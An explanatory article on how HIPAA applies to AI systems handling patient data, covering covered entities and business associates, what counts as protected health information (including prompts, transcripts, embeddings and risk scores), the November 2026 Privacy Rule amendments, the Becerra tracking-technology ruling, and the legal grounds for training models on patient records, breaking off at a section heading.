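# HIPAA and AI: what counts as protected health information, and what the law requires of models that handle patient data

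## What HIPAA is and which AI systems it covers

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) is the US federal law that governs how hospitals, doctors, health insurers and their contractors use, share and protect patient information. It binds only certain organisations, so the same blood test result can be covered in a hospital's database but not in a phone app. The law has no separate category for AI. Whether it covers a chatbot, a transcription tool or a model that predicts infections depends on who holds the patient data the system uses, and on whose behalf.

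### How an insurance law came to govern privacy

President Bill Clinton signed the Act on 21 August 1996. Its sponsors wanted workers to keep their health insurance when they changed jobs, and they wanted less fraud and cheaper, standardised electronic billing. *Explaining HIPAA* (Rijo, 2026) describes privacy as "a secondary instruction". The Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule* explains that Congress planned to pass a separate privacy law and told the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to write privacy standards if it did not do so in time. Congress did not pass one, and HHS published the Privacy Rule on 28 December 2000. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews major rules for Congress, reported on it two months later in *Standards for Privacy of Individually Identifiable Health Information* (2001).

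Most of what people mean by "HIPAA" is regulation that HHS wrote and can amend. The Privacy Rule limits how an organisation may use protected health information (PHI), which is, roughly, health information that identifies a patient or that someone could reasonably use to identify one. It also limits disclosure of PHI to anyone outside the organisation and gives patients rights, including a right to copies of their records. The Security Rule of 2003 requires safeguards for electronic PHI. HHS proposed a stricter version in January 2025 that is not yet final. The law firm CCSB, in its *HIPAA Update* (2026), expects that version to cover AI training data explicitly. The Breach Notification Rule of 2009 requires an organisation that loses control of PHI to tell the patients and HHS, and sometimes the press.

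That last rule came from the HITECH Act, part of the 2009 economic stimulus law. The act paid hospitals to adopt electronic records and, because this would put far more patient data on computers, also strengthened HIPAA. It raised the penalties, let state attorneys general sue, and extended parts of HIPAA to the contractors who handle records for hospitals and insurers. HHS added these changes to its regulations in January 2013 through what is commonly called the Omnibus Rule, which GAO lists as "Modifications to the HIPAA Privacy, Security, Enforcement, and Breach Notification Rules."

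The Office for Civil Rights (OCR), part of HHS, enforces these rules. It investigates complaints and breach reports, and it can impose fines, though it usually settles. Patients cannot sue under HIPAA, but they can complain to OCR or sue under state law where it gives them grounds. HIPAA sets a minimum, and stricter state privacy laws also apply.

### Covered entities and business associates

HIPAA binds two kinds of organisation. The first, a covered entity, is a health plan, a health care clearinghouse (a company that converts billing data between formats), or a health care provider that bills or carries out certain other standard transactions electronically. Health plans include private insurers as well as Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes. Practically all hospitals are covered because they file insurance claims electronically, but a therapist who takes only cash and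 never deals with an insurer may not be.

A business associate is an outside person or company that handles PHI on behalf of a covered entity. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists claims processing, data analysis and utilisation review (checking whether treatment was necessary) as typical work. Before a business associate receives any PHI, the two sides must sign a business associate agreement, a contract that sets out what the business associate may do with the data. A company becomes a business associate by doing the work, even if it hasn't signed an agreement, so if it stores a clinic's records without one, both it and the clinic have broken the rules.

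Two details of the definition matter a good deal for AI. Since the Omnibus Rule, a company that only stores PHI counts as a business associate, even if none of its staff look at it, and HHS applies this to cloud companies that hold only encrypted records and have no key. If a business associate passes PHI to a subcontractor to do part of the job, the subcontractor also becomes a business associate, and the same applies to each further subcontractor that receives PHI.

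HIPAA can cover only part of an organisation. The Congressional Research Service describes "hybrid entities", single legal bodies that do both health care work and other work. The usual example is a university with a medical centre. If the university designates the medical centre as its health care component, HIPAA treats a transfer of PHI from the centre to another department, such as computer science, much like a transfer to an outsider.

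### Where patient data goes in an AI system

Most of the AI systems at issue are now large language models, programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. During training, an algorithm runs the model over a large amount of text and adjusts the model's weights to improve its predictions. The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine the model's outputs, so anyone with a copy of them and suitable computers can run the model. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of data, for example on a hospital's old discharge summaries so that it writes in the hospital's style.

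Using a finished model, unlike training it, does not change its weights. A user or a piece of software gives the model text, called a prompt. The company that runs the model receives the prompt, may keep it for a time, and may choose to train a later model on it. In retrieval, software first searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and copies them into the prompt. A doctor who asks a retrieval system about a patient's allergies gets an answer drawn from the chart, and the chart itself stays in the hospital's database.

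Identifiable records that a hospital holds are PHI whether it trains a model on them, retrieves from them or pastes them into a prompt, so the technique makes little difference to whether HIPAA applies. The technique does affect deletion, because a hospital can delete a record from a database or make its contractor delete a stored prompt, but it has no comparably simple way to remove one patient's record from a model's weights.

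### Deciding whether HIPAA applies

HIPAA applies to a copy of health data only if its holder is a covered entity or holds the data on behalf of one. Anyone else's copy is not covered, however intimate the contents, even if HIPAA protects an identical copy at a hospital.

A hospital might train a model on its own records to predict which inpatients will develop sepsis, run it on its own servers and show the scores to its own nurses. The hospital is a covered entity, so HIPAA governs the training data, the live data fed to the model and the scores recorded in patients' charts. No business associate is involved because the data never leave the hospital. Few hospitals own the computers needed for large models, so they are more likely to rent them from a cloud company, which is then a business associate. A vendor that sells the hospital a model to install on the hospital's machines is not a business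 associate if it never sees patient data, but it becomes one as soon as its engineers log in to fix a fault and can see charts.

An AI scribe is software that records the conversation between doctor and patient, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note. If a clinic buys one from a start-up, the start-up receives and creates PHI on the clinic's behalf. It is therefore a business associate and needs an agreement with the clinic before the first recording. Such start-ups often send the transcript to a larger AI developer instead of running their own language model, and that developer may run its model on a third company's cloud. All of these companies are business associates, and each signs an agreement with the company that hired it, so the clinic needs a contract only with the start-up. How the start-up may use the recordings for its own benefit, such as to improve a product it sells to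 other clinics, depends on the agreement and on the legal ground for that use. If the patient records the same conversation with an app on her own phone, HIPAA does not cover the recording, because the app company is working for her.

In the third case, which is probably common, a doctor pastes a patient's notes into a personal account with a consumer chatbot and asks for a summary. The doctor belongs to a covered entity (or is one, in a solo practice), and the chatbot company has no business associate agreement with it. The Privacy Rule lets a doctor share PHI with another clinician who is treating the patient, but the chatbot company is not treating anyone, so sending it the notes is plainly an unlawful disclosure. Turning off the setting that lets the company train on conversations does not make the disclosure lawful, because the company still receives the notes. The hospital is responsible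 for its staff's conduct. If it had bought access to the same model under such an agreement, the doctor could have lawfully asked for the same summary.

It is less clear whether the chatbot company also takes on duties in that case, though the doctor's liability does not depend on this. Under HHS's guidance on cloud services, a storage company is a business associate even when it does not know what its customer is storing, but it has a defence if it corrects a violation within 30 days of when it knew, or should have known, about it. It is uncertain how far that reasoning extends to a consumer chatbot, whose terms of use may forbid uploading patient data.

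Finally, a patient downloads her own records and uploads them to a consumer product such as ChatGPT Health, a section of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched in January 2026 and to which users can connect medical records and wellness apps. Patients may do as they like with their own records. Neither she nor OpenAI is a covered entity, and OpenAI holds the records for her rather than for the hospital, so HIPAA does not protect the copy in her account. OpenAI promised at the launch not to train its main models on these conversations, but OCR has no power to enforce that promise. OpenAI also sells hospitals a version of ChatGPT that uses the same technology under business associate agreements, and HIPAA does apply to that version.

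HIPAA's limits surprise people, and not only with chatbots. The Petrie-Flom Center, a health law institute at Harvard, gives the example of a prescription list, which HIPAA protects in the pharmacy's records but not in the app the customer used to find a coupon. In an article that Techdirt republished in September 2026, the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva gives other examples of unprotected data, such as period trackers, heart-rate monitors, internet searches about a diagnosis and DNA samples sent to genealogy companies. Data can also gain protection when it moves. Johnson (2026), *Bill Seeking HIPAA-like Protections for Consumer Health Data Advanced by Senate Committee*, gives the example of a blood pressure reading, which is unprotected in a wellness app but becomes protected when a physician enters it in the patient's chart.

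### The Privacy Rule amendments of November 2026

Patients have had a right to copies of their records since the original Privacy Rule. On 19 November 2026 HHS published amendments that make this right quicker to use and include consumer apps in it for the first time. HHS had proposed the changes in January 2021, according to its *HIPAA Privacy Rule and Care Coordination*. The amendments (91 Fed. Reg. 74848) take effect on 19 January 2027, according to GAO's review of 3 December 2026, *Department of Health and Human Services*. Organisations then have about six months to comply, until 19 July 2027 according to Gayed (2026), in *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*. HHS said it wanted to remove obstacles to coordinated care and to "value-based" care, in which insurers pay for results rather than the number of procedures.

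Under the amended rule, a covered entity must provide the records as soon as practicable and no later than 15 calendar days after the request. Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, reports that the entity may extend this deadline once, by up to 30 days, and must respond sooner where another law sets a shorter limit. The change cuts the standard limit from 30 days to 15 and the maximum, with an extension, from 60 to 45. Gayed adds that access through a portal or an app will be free. The old 30-day limit applies until the compliance date.

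For AI products, the more important change is the new definition of a "personal health application", which Pennic describes as an app that the consumer directs and that no covered entity or business associate manages. His examples are apps in the Medicare App Library and apps that let individuals fetch their records through TEFCA, the federal framework for exchanging records nationwide. According to Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026), the right of access now includes delivery to such an app when the covered entity can produce the records in that form. A consumer chatbot that a patient connects to her own records seems to fit the definition. It excludes products that act for a health care organisation, so a chatbot that a hospital offers patients on its website is not a personal health application, and HIPAA covers it.

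There is demand for this. Health Data Management quotes Kristen Valdes, who has had to deal with more than 40 patient portals for a daughter with a rare disease. Many of those portals run on the same software at different hospitals. Valdes also has a business interest in the change, because she founded b.well Connected Health, which supplies the medical records connection in ChatGPT Health.

According to Johnson, information that a hospital sends to a patient at her request is generally no longer subject to HIPAA, and the same holds when she has it sent to an app of her choosing. The hospital's original stays protected. Under HHS's earlier guidance on apps, hospitals are not liable for what such an app later does with the data, and they may not refuse a request because they distrust the app. The amendments will therefore move more identifiable records, sooner and at no charge, to companies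 that HIPAA does not bind. Patients should still get their records, which are theirs to use, but the law outside HIPAA becomes more important as a result.

### What protects health data outside HIPAA

The main specific federal rule for health data outside HIPAA is the Health Breach Notification Rule, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. It applies to companies not covered by HIPAA that offer "personal health records", meaning electronic records that can draw on several sources. The FTC's policy statement *On Breaches by Health Apps and Other Connected Devices* (2021) reads that definition broadly. For example, a blood sugar app qualifies even if the user types in the readings and the app takes only calendar dates from the phone. After a breach, the company must notify the users and the FTC, and in some cases the media.

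The statement also said that an app commits a breach if it discloses sensitive health information without the user's authorisation, even if nobody has broken in. The FTC wrote both interpretations into the rule in 2024. When it issued the statement, the FTC acknowledged that it had never enforced the rule. It brought its first case in 2023, against the discount app GoodRx. GoodRx had promised users privacy but shared their prescriptions and health conditions with Facebook and Google, and it paid $1.5 million.

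ChatGPT Health, which can combine hospital records with data from wellness apps, seems to fit the FTC's description of a personal health record. It is less clear whether a general chatbot does when someone only describes a symptom to it. Even where the FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule applies, it mainly requires companies to report breaches. It does not limit how much health data a company may collect or how long it may keep them, and a user who clicks "agree" to sharing has usually given the company the authorization it needs. The FTC can also act against a company that breaks its own privacy promises, for example if OpenAI trained on conversations it had said it would not use for training.

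Washington State's My Health My Data Act, which has applied to most companies since March 2024, goes further. A company must get consent before it collects or shares consumer health data beyond what it needs to provide the requested service, and it needs a separate signed authorisation to sell the data. Consumers can demand to see their data or have it deleted, and they can sue, which HIPAA does not allow. The Act excludes PHI covered by HIPAA. Its definition of health data includes what a company infers about someone's health from other information, including through machine learning. If a shopping site's model infers from purchases that a customer is pregnant, the site holds consumer health data under the Act, but HIPAA would not cover that inference. The Act protects people in Washington and people whose data companies process there, and most other states have nothing as strict.

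A bill in Congress is meant to fill the gap nationally. Senator Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, who chairs the Senate health committee, introduced the Health Information Privacy Reform Act, S. 3097, on 4 November 2025. Inside Privacy's *U.S. Senate Introduces the Health Information Privacy Reform Act* describes its aim as extending protections like HIPAA's to organisations that HIPAA does not regulate. The committee approved a rewritten version by 22 votes to 0 on 30 July 2026, and the U.S. Congress' *Health Information Privacy Reform Act* (2026) entry shows that it reported the bill to the full Senate on 4 August.

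According to Alston & Bird's *HIPRA Advances Out of Senate HELP Committee* (2026), the rewritten bill would bar companies such as makers of wearables and health apps from collecting or keeping more health data than is reasonably necessary. They would need written authorisation to sell the data or use it for marketing, and could not give it to a government agency without a warrant, subpoena or similar order. HHS would also have to issue binding rules on how much data a developer may use to train, validate and run an AI model, and review those rules at least every three years. The version Cassidy first introduced would have made hospitals warn patients that records lose HIPAA's protection once released to them. Johnson still lists that warning among the bill's provisions, but Alston & Bird compared the two texts and found that the committee's version had dropped it.

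The unanimous vote is a good sign for the bill, but Alston & Bird named Senate floor time as its biggest hurdle, and the House would have to pass it as well. If both chambers have not passed Cassidy's bill when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced, possibly by a new sponsor. Even if it became law, HHS would have 18 months to write the regulations.

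## Deciding whether information is protected health information

An organisation that HIPAA binds still has to work out which of its information the law protects. The legal definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 160.103 Definitions* (2020), nests three terms inside one another. "Health information" is the widest, and in *Definitions*, part of its original proposal for the Privacy Rule, HHS used it for everything that the Act's data rules govern. "Individually identifiable health information" is the portion that points to a particular person. PHI is that portion minus four exclusions. In practice the three definitions come down to four questions:

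1. Did a health care provider, health plan, employer or health care clearinghouse create or receive the information?
2. Does it relate to someone's past, present or future physical or mental health or condition, to care they receive, or to payment for that care?
3. Does it identify that person, or is there a reasonable basis to believe that someone could use it to identify them?
4. Does it fall outside all the exclusions?

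Information is PHI if the answer to all four questions is yes. The wording behind these questions dates from the Omnibus Rule of 2013 or earlier. Pennic reports that the November 2026 amendments add definitions of "electronic health record" and "personal health application". Neither definition affects the questions. A 2024 rule on reproductive health care changed other definitions in the same section of the regulations, but a federal court in Texas struck down most of that rule on 18 June 2025, according to HHS's *Regulatory Initiatives*.

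### The source of the information

This test covers information received as well as information created, so a letter from a patient's employer or a file from a data broker passes once it reaches a hospital.

The definition of individually identifiable health information includes information held by employers, even though HIPAA does not bind them as employers. A factory's folder of sick notes therefore meets the definition, but the Privacy Rule does not protect it.

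The list doesn't include business associates, but it still covers a transcript that an AI scribe company creates, because the clinic receives the transcript. The same regulation also defines a business associate as someone who "creates, receives, maintains, or transmits" PHI for a covered entity, which implies that a business associate can create PHI.

### Health, care or payment

Most of the information a hospital holds about its patients passes this test. An invoice relates to payment, and an appointment relates to care even if nobody records the reason for it. The definition applies however sensitive the information is, so a record of a sprained ankle counts as much as a psychiatric diagnosis.

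According to the HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012), a name, address and phone number in a public phone book are not PHI because they aren't related to anyone's health. The same entry is PHI if it appears with an indication that the person was treated at a certain clinic. A bare list of names can therefore be PHI if its heading is "Oncology patients".

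A Social Security number identifies one person but discloses nothing about their health, so it is not PHI in a bank's files or alone on a slip of paper. It becomes PHI when it appears beside a treatment code in a hospital's billing file. OCR names it among the common identifiers that count as PHI when someone can associate them with health information. The number can be PHI even without a diagnosis next to it. If a hospital exports a column of Social Security numbers from its patient database to a software company that knows the source, the company learns that each of those people is a patient.

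Health information also includes genetic information. HHS took that view in guidance before the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 required it to write the view into the Privacy Rule, according to the HHS explanation reprinted in *HIPAA Regulations* by the law firm Bricker Graydon. The definition covers information about a person's relatives, so a note in a patient's chart that her father had Huntington's disease is genetic information about her. Her age and sex are not genetic information, although they can still be PHI as part of her record.

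### Identifying a person

OCR also contrasts a hospital bill with a health plan's report that the average age of its members is 45. The bill is PHI because it includes the patient's name along with the charges. The report is not PHI, even though the plan computed the average from individual members' records, because nobody could reasonably use it to identify a member. This depends on the size of the group, since the average age of a group of one is that person's age.

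Under the "reasonable basis" standard, a record can identify someone without naming them. A note about a teenager with a very rare disease, in a town with one high school, could be enough for a neighbour or a local reporter to identify the patient.

Safe Harbor, one of the two methods by which a covered entity can de-identify its records, lists eighteen identifiers, such as names, phone numbers and medical record numbers. Many people believe this list defines PHI, but the definition does not include it. A phone book contains many of these identifiers but no PHI. A record with all eighteen removed is still PHI if the hospital actually knows that someone could identify the patient from what remains. A record that keeps some of them, such as admission dates, can stop being PHI if a qualified expert finds and documents that the risk of identification is very small.

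The belief has some basis, though, because § 164.514(b) of the Privacy Rule lets a covered entity determine that health information does not identify anyone "only if" it meets the conditions of one of the two methods. A hospital therefore can't take the name off a discharge summary, decide informally that the rest is anonymous and send it out. If the summary still includes the admission date, the hospital needs an expert's finding. So the list is a poor guide to what counts as PHI, but a hospital that ignores it will have trouble showing that a patient's record falls outside the definition.

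### The four exclusions

The definition of PHI excludes education records under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), the federal law on school records. It also excludes the treatment records of students who are adults or attend college, as long as clinicians make those records and use them only for treatment. If a campus clinic uses an AI scribe, the transcript of a student's visit is therefore usually not PHI, but the transcript of a professor's visit is PHI if the clinic is a covered entity. If a university hospital treats patients regardless of whether they are students, its records on students are PHI too.

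PHI excludes employment records that a covered entity holds in its role as an employer. A sick note in a nurse's personnel file at her hospital is therefore not PHI, but her chart is if she has an operation there. If the hospital builds one assistant to answer questions about staff leave and another to answer questions about patients, both sets of data may include the same person, and even the same illness, with different legal protection.

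The last exclusion covers people who have been dead for more than 50 years. HHS counts from the date of death, as it explains in *Health Information of Deceased Individuals*, so in December 2026 the exclusion reaches people who died before December 1976. Hospitals that want to train a model on old paper archives can't go by the date of the chart, because a child treated in 1955 may still be alive. Information about someone long dead can also be information about a living patient. If a patient's chart records that her grandmother died of breast cancer in 1960, that is still the patient's own genetic information.

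### Prompts, transcripts and embeddings

The definition covers information "in any form or medium", and it was general enough in 2000 that HHS has not needed a separate category for what AI systems take in or produce. These inputs and outputs are protected health information if they meet the same tests as any other information.

If a nurse asks the hospital's assistant to summarise Maria Lopez's kidney results, the prompt is PHI even before the software adds anything from the chart, because a provider created it, it concerns a patient's care, and it names the patient. A question about the right warfarin dose for a 71-year-old woman with kidney disease probably doesn't identify anyone by itself, because many women fit that description. But if the assistant runs inside the medical record system and logs the patient's record number beside each question, the log identifies her.

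PHI includes spoken information, so a conversation in the consulting room is PHI before an AI scribe writes any of it down. The recording and the transcript are PHI too. They may contain PHI about people who have never been patients at the clinic, because patients talk about their families. HHS recognised long ago, in commentary that also appears in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*, that one person's record may contain another person's health information. If a patient mentions that her daughter Anna has been depressed since giving birth, the clinic holds health information about Anna.

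Embeddings can also be PHI. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Retrieval software uses embeddings to find the passages of a chart that are relevant to a question. The software normally stores each embedding with a pointer to its source passage, often along with the patient's record number. In that form the embedding identifies the patient, even though the numbers alone look anonymous. OCR treats disclosing a code that lets someone re-identify records as disclosing PHI, so sending embeddings with the key to the record numbers discloses PHI, just as sending the names would.

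An embedding without a pointer is harder to classify. It is still information about the patient's health that the hospital created, and software can often reconstruct much of a short text from its embedding. If that text contained the patient's name or enough detail to find her, there is a reasonable basis to believe that the embedding can be used to identify her. A cautious hospital should treat the embedding of a note like the note itself, unless it de-identified the note first or an expert has assessed the embeddings. It is even harder to determine whether a model's weights can be PHI, because they mix the influence of all the training records.

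### Summaries, risk scores and false statements

A model's summary of one patient's chart is PHI, and omitting her name doesn't change that if the software files the summary in her chart. A summary of the past year's 10,000 emergency visits is more like the average age in OCR's example, unless it includes a recognisable case. Language models often include examples, so a hospital should check such a summary for recognisable cases before publishing it.

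Suppose a hospital's model uses a named patient's prescriptions and missed appointments to estimate a 27% chance that she will misuse opioids within a year. She has never mentioned opioids, and no doctor has raised the subject. The score is still PHI because a provider created it, it relates to her future health, and the hospital has attached it to her name. The definition does not require that the patient supplied the information or that a clinician confirmed it.

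The score is information about the patient, even though it means only that about 27 in every 100 patients with similar records go on to misuse opioids. The hospital assigned it to her and may treat her differently because of it. Doctors routinely draw conclusions about individuals from data on groups, and "probably early Parkinson's" in a chart is clearly health information. Even if the score described only the group, a list of named patients and their scores would still show that the hospital treats them.

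A model can produce PHI from data that are not medical. A health insurer that predicts pregnancy from its members' shopping habits creates PHI, but a shop that makes the same prediction for its own marketing does not.

The definition of PHI has no accuracy requirement. If an AI scribe writes that a patient smokes when she told the doctor she never has, the sentence still relates to her health and identifies her. The Privacy Rule also lets patients ask for corrections to their records, and lets the hospital refuse if the record is accurate and complete. That right would make little sense if inaccurate entries were not PHI. Excluding them would also be unworkable, because a hospital would have to check whether each statement was true before knowing whether to protect it. If retrieval software confuses two charts and reports one man's HIV infection under another man's name, the hospital should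 treat the result as PHI about the man it names.

Suppose a medical school asks a model to invent a teaching case, and it produces Robert Chen, 62, with cirrhosis. If a real Robert Chen happens to have the same age and diagnosis, the text still isn't PHI, because it isn't about him. It would be different if the model had learned from the real man's chart and was reproducing it. A reader of the output usually can't tell which has happened.

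### American Hospital Association v. Becerra

The main court ruling on the edges of the definition concerned website tracking technologies rather than AI. These are pieces of code that report what visitors do on a website, often to an outside analytics or advertising company. They commonly collect the visitor's IP address, a number that identifies a device's connection to the internet. In a December 2022 bulletin, OCR said that a hospital using them could be disclosing PHI even on a public page that requires no login, if the page dealt with specific health conditions or health care providers.

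Two hospital associations and a regional health system sued over the bulletin. In March 2024, days before its brief was due, HHS revised the bulletin so that whether the record of a visit is PHI depends on why the visitor came to the page. The revised text, still on HHS's website, gives the example of a student who looks at a hospital's list of cancer services for a term paper. The record of that visit is not PHI, even if it identifies the student, but it would be PHI if the visitor had a brain tumour and was looking for a second opinion.

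On 20 June 2024, Judge Mark Pittman of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas ruled for the hospitals (*Opinion & Order*, 2024). HHS had argued that its bulletin could not be challenged because it disclaimed any force of law. Pittman disagreed, reasoning that a hospital can't know why someone opens a page, so it would have to treat every visit as PHI to be sure of complying.

Pittman then held that an IP address plus a page visit fails the definition in two ways. The hospitals had given the hypothetical examples of John Smith, who visits a page for booking dialysis, and Mary Jones, who visits one about Alzheimer's disease. Either might be a researcher, a hospital employee or someone helping a relative. HHS replied that, as a matter of common sense, some visitors come about their own health. Pittman said he would not disagree even if HHS had said most visitors do, but that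 it made no difference, because Congress wrote "relates to" rather than "may relate to" and attached the words "reasonable basis" only to the question of identity.

That part of the opinion follows the text closely. Pittman's reasoning on identity is less convincing. He held that a "reasonable basis" for identifying someone does not include information that supports at most an inference, and that without the visitor's motive the data could never identify anyone's PHI. But a missing motive doesn't make it harder to identify the visitor. An IP address can sometimes lead to a person, which is presumably why it is one of the eighteen Safe Harbor identifiers. His objection is really that nobody knows whether the visitor has the condition, which he had already dealt with under "relates to".

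In his *Final Judgment*, Judge Pittman of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas declared this part of the bulletin unlawful because HHS had exceeded its authority. He vacated it, cancelling its legal effect, but refused to also issue an injunction. He left the rest of the bulletin in place and called much of it "legally and pragmatically sound".

HHS appealed, then withdrew the appeal on 29 August 2024, according to the law firm Proskauer. In July 2026 the bulletin was still on HHS's website, under a note that the department was "evaluating its next steps". Hospitals should therefore assume that OCR stands by the parts that survived the ruling. Under those parts, tracking code on pages behind a login generally has access to PHI, and so does code that collects what people type when they book an appointment or enter symptoms in an online checker. A district court's opinion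 does not bind other courts, so they may read the definition differently. They also owe HHS's reading less deference than before, because eight days after Pittman's ruling the Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine requiring judges to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute.

Commentary in the National Law Review warned that uncertainty remains about PHI and its intersection with AI. Suppose a visitor to a hospital's public website asks its chatbot for the symptoms of Parkinson's disease and leaves only an IP address. She is in much the same position as someone who reads a page about Parkinson's, so Pittman's reasoning would put the record outside HIPAA. If she types that she has had a tremor since March and gives an email address for an appointment, she has revealed why she came. HHS treats such details as PHI even if she has never been the hospital's patient. Pittman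 would probably agree, since he wrote that the Privacy Rule would apply if a website asked visitors their motive through a dropdown box. He called that scenario "admittedly bizarre", but a chatbot that begins by asking why the visitor came does much the same thing.

The ruling does little to support a hospital's argument that a patient's risk score is a mere inference. Pittman rejected an inference about the motives of visitors the hospital did not know, whereas a risk score is an inference the hospital itself has made and recorded about someone it treats. A difficult case between the two would be if a hospital's marketing software guessed from browsing that a visitor to its public pages was pregnant and stored the guess with her IP address. The guess is about her health, whatever her reason for visiting, so the "relates to" objection is much weaker. Pittman's opinion leaves unclear whether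 the IP address is enough to identify her.

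## Finding a legal ground to use patient data in a model

A hospital may use or disclose PHI only where the Privacy Rule allows. Training a model on PHI and sending PHI to a model in a prompt are both uses or disclosures, so each needs a legal ground, and the two grounds may differ. Hospitals try treatment, payment and health care operations first because these need no permission from the patient. If none of them applies, the hospital can rely on research, which needs the patient's written authorisation or a waiver from an institutional review board or privacy board, or it can share a limited data set. It can also de-identify the records, after which HIPAA no longer restricts their use.

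Patients learn about the uses that don't require their permission mainly from the hospital's privacy notice, which doesn't have to mention AI. Hospitals must currently try to get patients to sign that they received the notice. Gayed reports that the November 2026 amendments drop that requirement.

Some records have stricter rules. A hospital needs an authorisation for most uses of psychotherapy notes, a therapist's notes on counselling sessions kept apart from the rest of the chart. A separate federal regulation, 42 CFR Part 2, requires consent for most uses of records from addiction treatment programmes. A hospital that wants to train a model on all its notes has to take out the psychotherapy notes and check whether the addiction patients consented.

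### Treatment

Treatment means providing, coordinating or managing a patient's care, including consultations and referrals between providers. An AI scribe that drafts visit notes clearly qualifies, as does a model that reads X-rays or warns nurses of possible sepsis.

Training a model is harder to classify as treatment. In its commentary on the original Privacy Rule, HHS tied treatment to the care of an individual patient and put work on whole populations under operations, and most patients in a training set were discharged long ago. HHS does let a doctor use one patient's information to treat another, so using a search tool to find earlier patients with the same rare tumour, to help choose a current patient's chemotherapy, is treatment. But a training run usually doesn't serve a particular patient as that search does. Operations covers most training for a hospital's own use, so hospitals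 gain little by stretching the definition of treatment.

The November amendments add a related permission, § 164.506(c)(6), which according to Gayed lets covered entities disclose PHI without authorisation to social services agencies, community organisations and home-based care providers to coordinate an individual's care. His example is a diabetic patient who misses appointments because of a housing problem, and whose insurer needs to talk to the housing agency. A hospital's discharge software could send such a referral. The hospital could not use this permission to send thousands of patients' records to a company that wants to predict who will need housing, because the permission covers only individual care.

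### Payment

Payment covers billing, claims management, checking whether a patient is insured and reviewing whether care was medically necessary. A hospital can use a model to suggest billing codes or draft an appeal when an insurer refuses a claim, and an insurer can use one to process requests for prior approval. HIPAA permits these uses of the data, but insurance law governs whether an insurer may let a model refuse care.

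A patient who pays for a service in full out of pocket can require the hospital not to tell her insurer about it, unless another law requires the disclosure. If she does, billing software that assembles claims from the whole chart has to recognise and leave out anything about that service, including a mention of it in a doctor's later note.

### Health care operations

Most hospital AI development relies on this ground. The definition lists many activities that support a covered entity's work, including quality improvement, staff training, fraud detection, business planning and general administration. A hospital can use it to train a model on its own records that predicts falls on its wards, or to fine-tune a language model on old discharge summaries to help staff draft new ones faster. Testing a purchased model on past patients' records before using it also counts, and so does creating de-identified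 data.

The activity has to relate to the hospital's work as a health care provider. Under the definition, the primary purpose of a quality improvement study also must not be to produce generalisable knowledge, meaning knowledge intended to apply beyond the hospital.

The operations ground is much narrower when two hospitals want to pool identifiable records. A hospital may disclose PHI for another covered entity's operations only if both have, or had, a relationship with the patient and the records concern that relationship. The purpose must also be quality improvement, a related activity such as reviewing staff performance, or detecting fraud. Two hospitals in the same city therefore cannot simply combine their full databases to get a larger training set, even if they share many patients. Hospitals that formally run joint programmes as an "organized health care arrangement" can share records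 more freely.

### Research

The Privacy Rule defines research as a systematic investigation, including development, testing and evaluation, "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A company can do research in this sense, and so can a hospital that hopes to profit from the results.

The patient's authorisation is the most straightforward basis. It must describe the information, name who will disclose and receive it, explain the purpose, give an expiry date or event, and carry the patient's signature. For research, the expiry can be "none". Since 2013, an authorisation has been able to cover future studies if it describes them well enough for the patient to expect that use. A hospital generally can't refuse ordinary treatment to someone who declines to sign. A patient who signs can revoke the authorisation later, but the hospital may keep using the information to the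 extent that it has already relied on the authorisation. This probably protects a finished training run, but not a new run that includes the patient's record.

Asking 200,000 former patients to sign is rarely realistic, so large studies usually rely on a waiver. An institutional review board, which reviews research on people, or a privacy board may waive authorisation if it finds that:

- the use involves no more than minimal risk to privacy, based on an adequate plan to protect the identifiers, a plan to destroy them at the earliest opportunity, and written assurances against reuse;
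- the research could not practicably go ahead without the waiver; and
- it could not practicably go ahead without the PHI.

The last condition is hard for AI projects to meet. If de-identified records would train the model nearly as well, the board should ask why the researchers need identifiable ones. The duty to destroy identifiers is also difficult to fulfil if the model has memorised some of them.

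A researcher who only wants to know whether a project is feasible can look at PHI without an authorisation or waiver, if doing so is necessary to prepare the research and no PHI leaves the hospital. That would allow a data scientist to count the sepsis cases in the archive, but not to train a model on them. Even if a project meets the Privacy Rule, separate federal rules on human research can require their own review.

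### A readmission model that becomes a product

Suppose too many of a hospital's patients come back within 30 days of discharge. The hospital trains a model on five years of its own records to predict who will return, and its nurses phone those patients in the first week. This use counts as health care operations, because the hospital is trying to improve its own care.

The hospital then publishes an article about the results. Publication alone does not turn the project into research, because the test is the study's primary purpose and many hospitals write up quality improvement work. HHS acknowledged in 2000 that a project's purpose can change, and said that a hospital should document the change to show that it had complied with the rule. Once the team's main aim is to find out what predicts readmission in general, it needs a research ground for further use of the records. In a dispute,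 the project's protocol or grant application would probably be better evidence of its purpose than the label the team gave it.

Two years later, a software company offers to license the model to forty other hospitals. If the hospital built the model for its own wards, the offer does not make the original training unlawful. But the model will need more work, because other hospitals have different patients and record their care differently. If the developers return to the original patients' records to build a version for the market, that is a new use. It is hard to classify as health care operations, because the hospital isn't improving its own care and selling software is not part of its work as a health care provider.

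The commercial version is less clearly research. The legal definition includes development and testing, but the work must aim to produce general knowledge, not only a product. A study of whether the model works across forty hospitals would plainly have that aim, and a board might approve it. A board would find it harder to approve work meant only to adapt the software for customers. For that work, the safest course is to train the commercial version on de-identified records, which the hospital may create as part of its operations.

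Each buyer can run the finished model on its own patients for treatment or operations. If the seller's engineers use a buyer's records to adjust the model, the seller becomes that buyer's business associate. It then needs permission and a valid legal ground to use those records in the version it sells to everyone else. Selling the model might also disclose patient records if its weights contain PHI.

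A hospital that planned from the start to sell the model has a much weaker case that the first training run counts as health care operations. It should therefore decide before training whether it will use the model commercially, even if it has no buyer yet.

### Limited data sets

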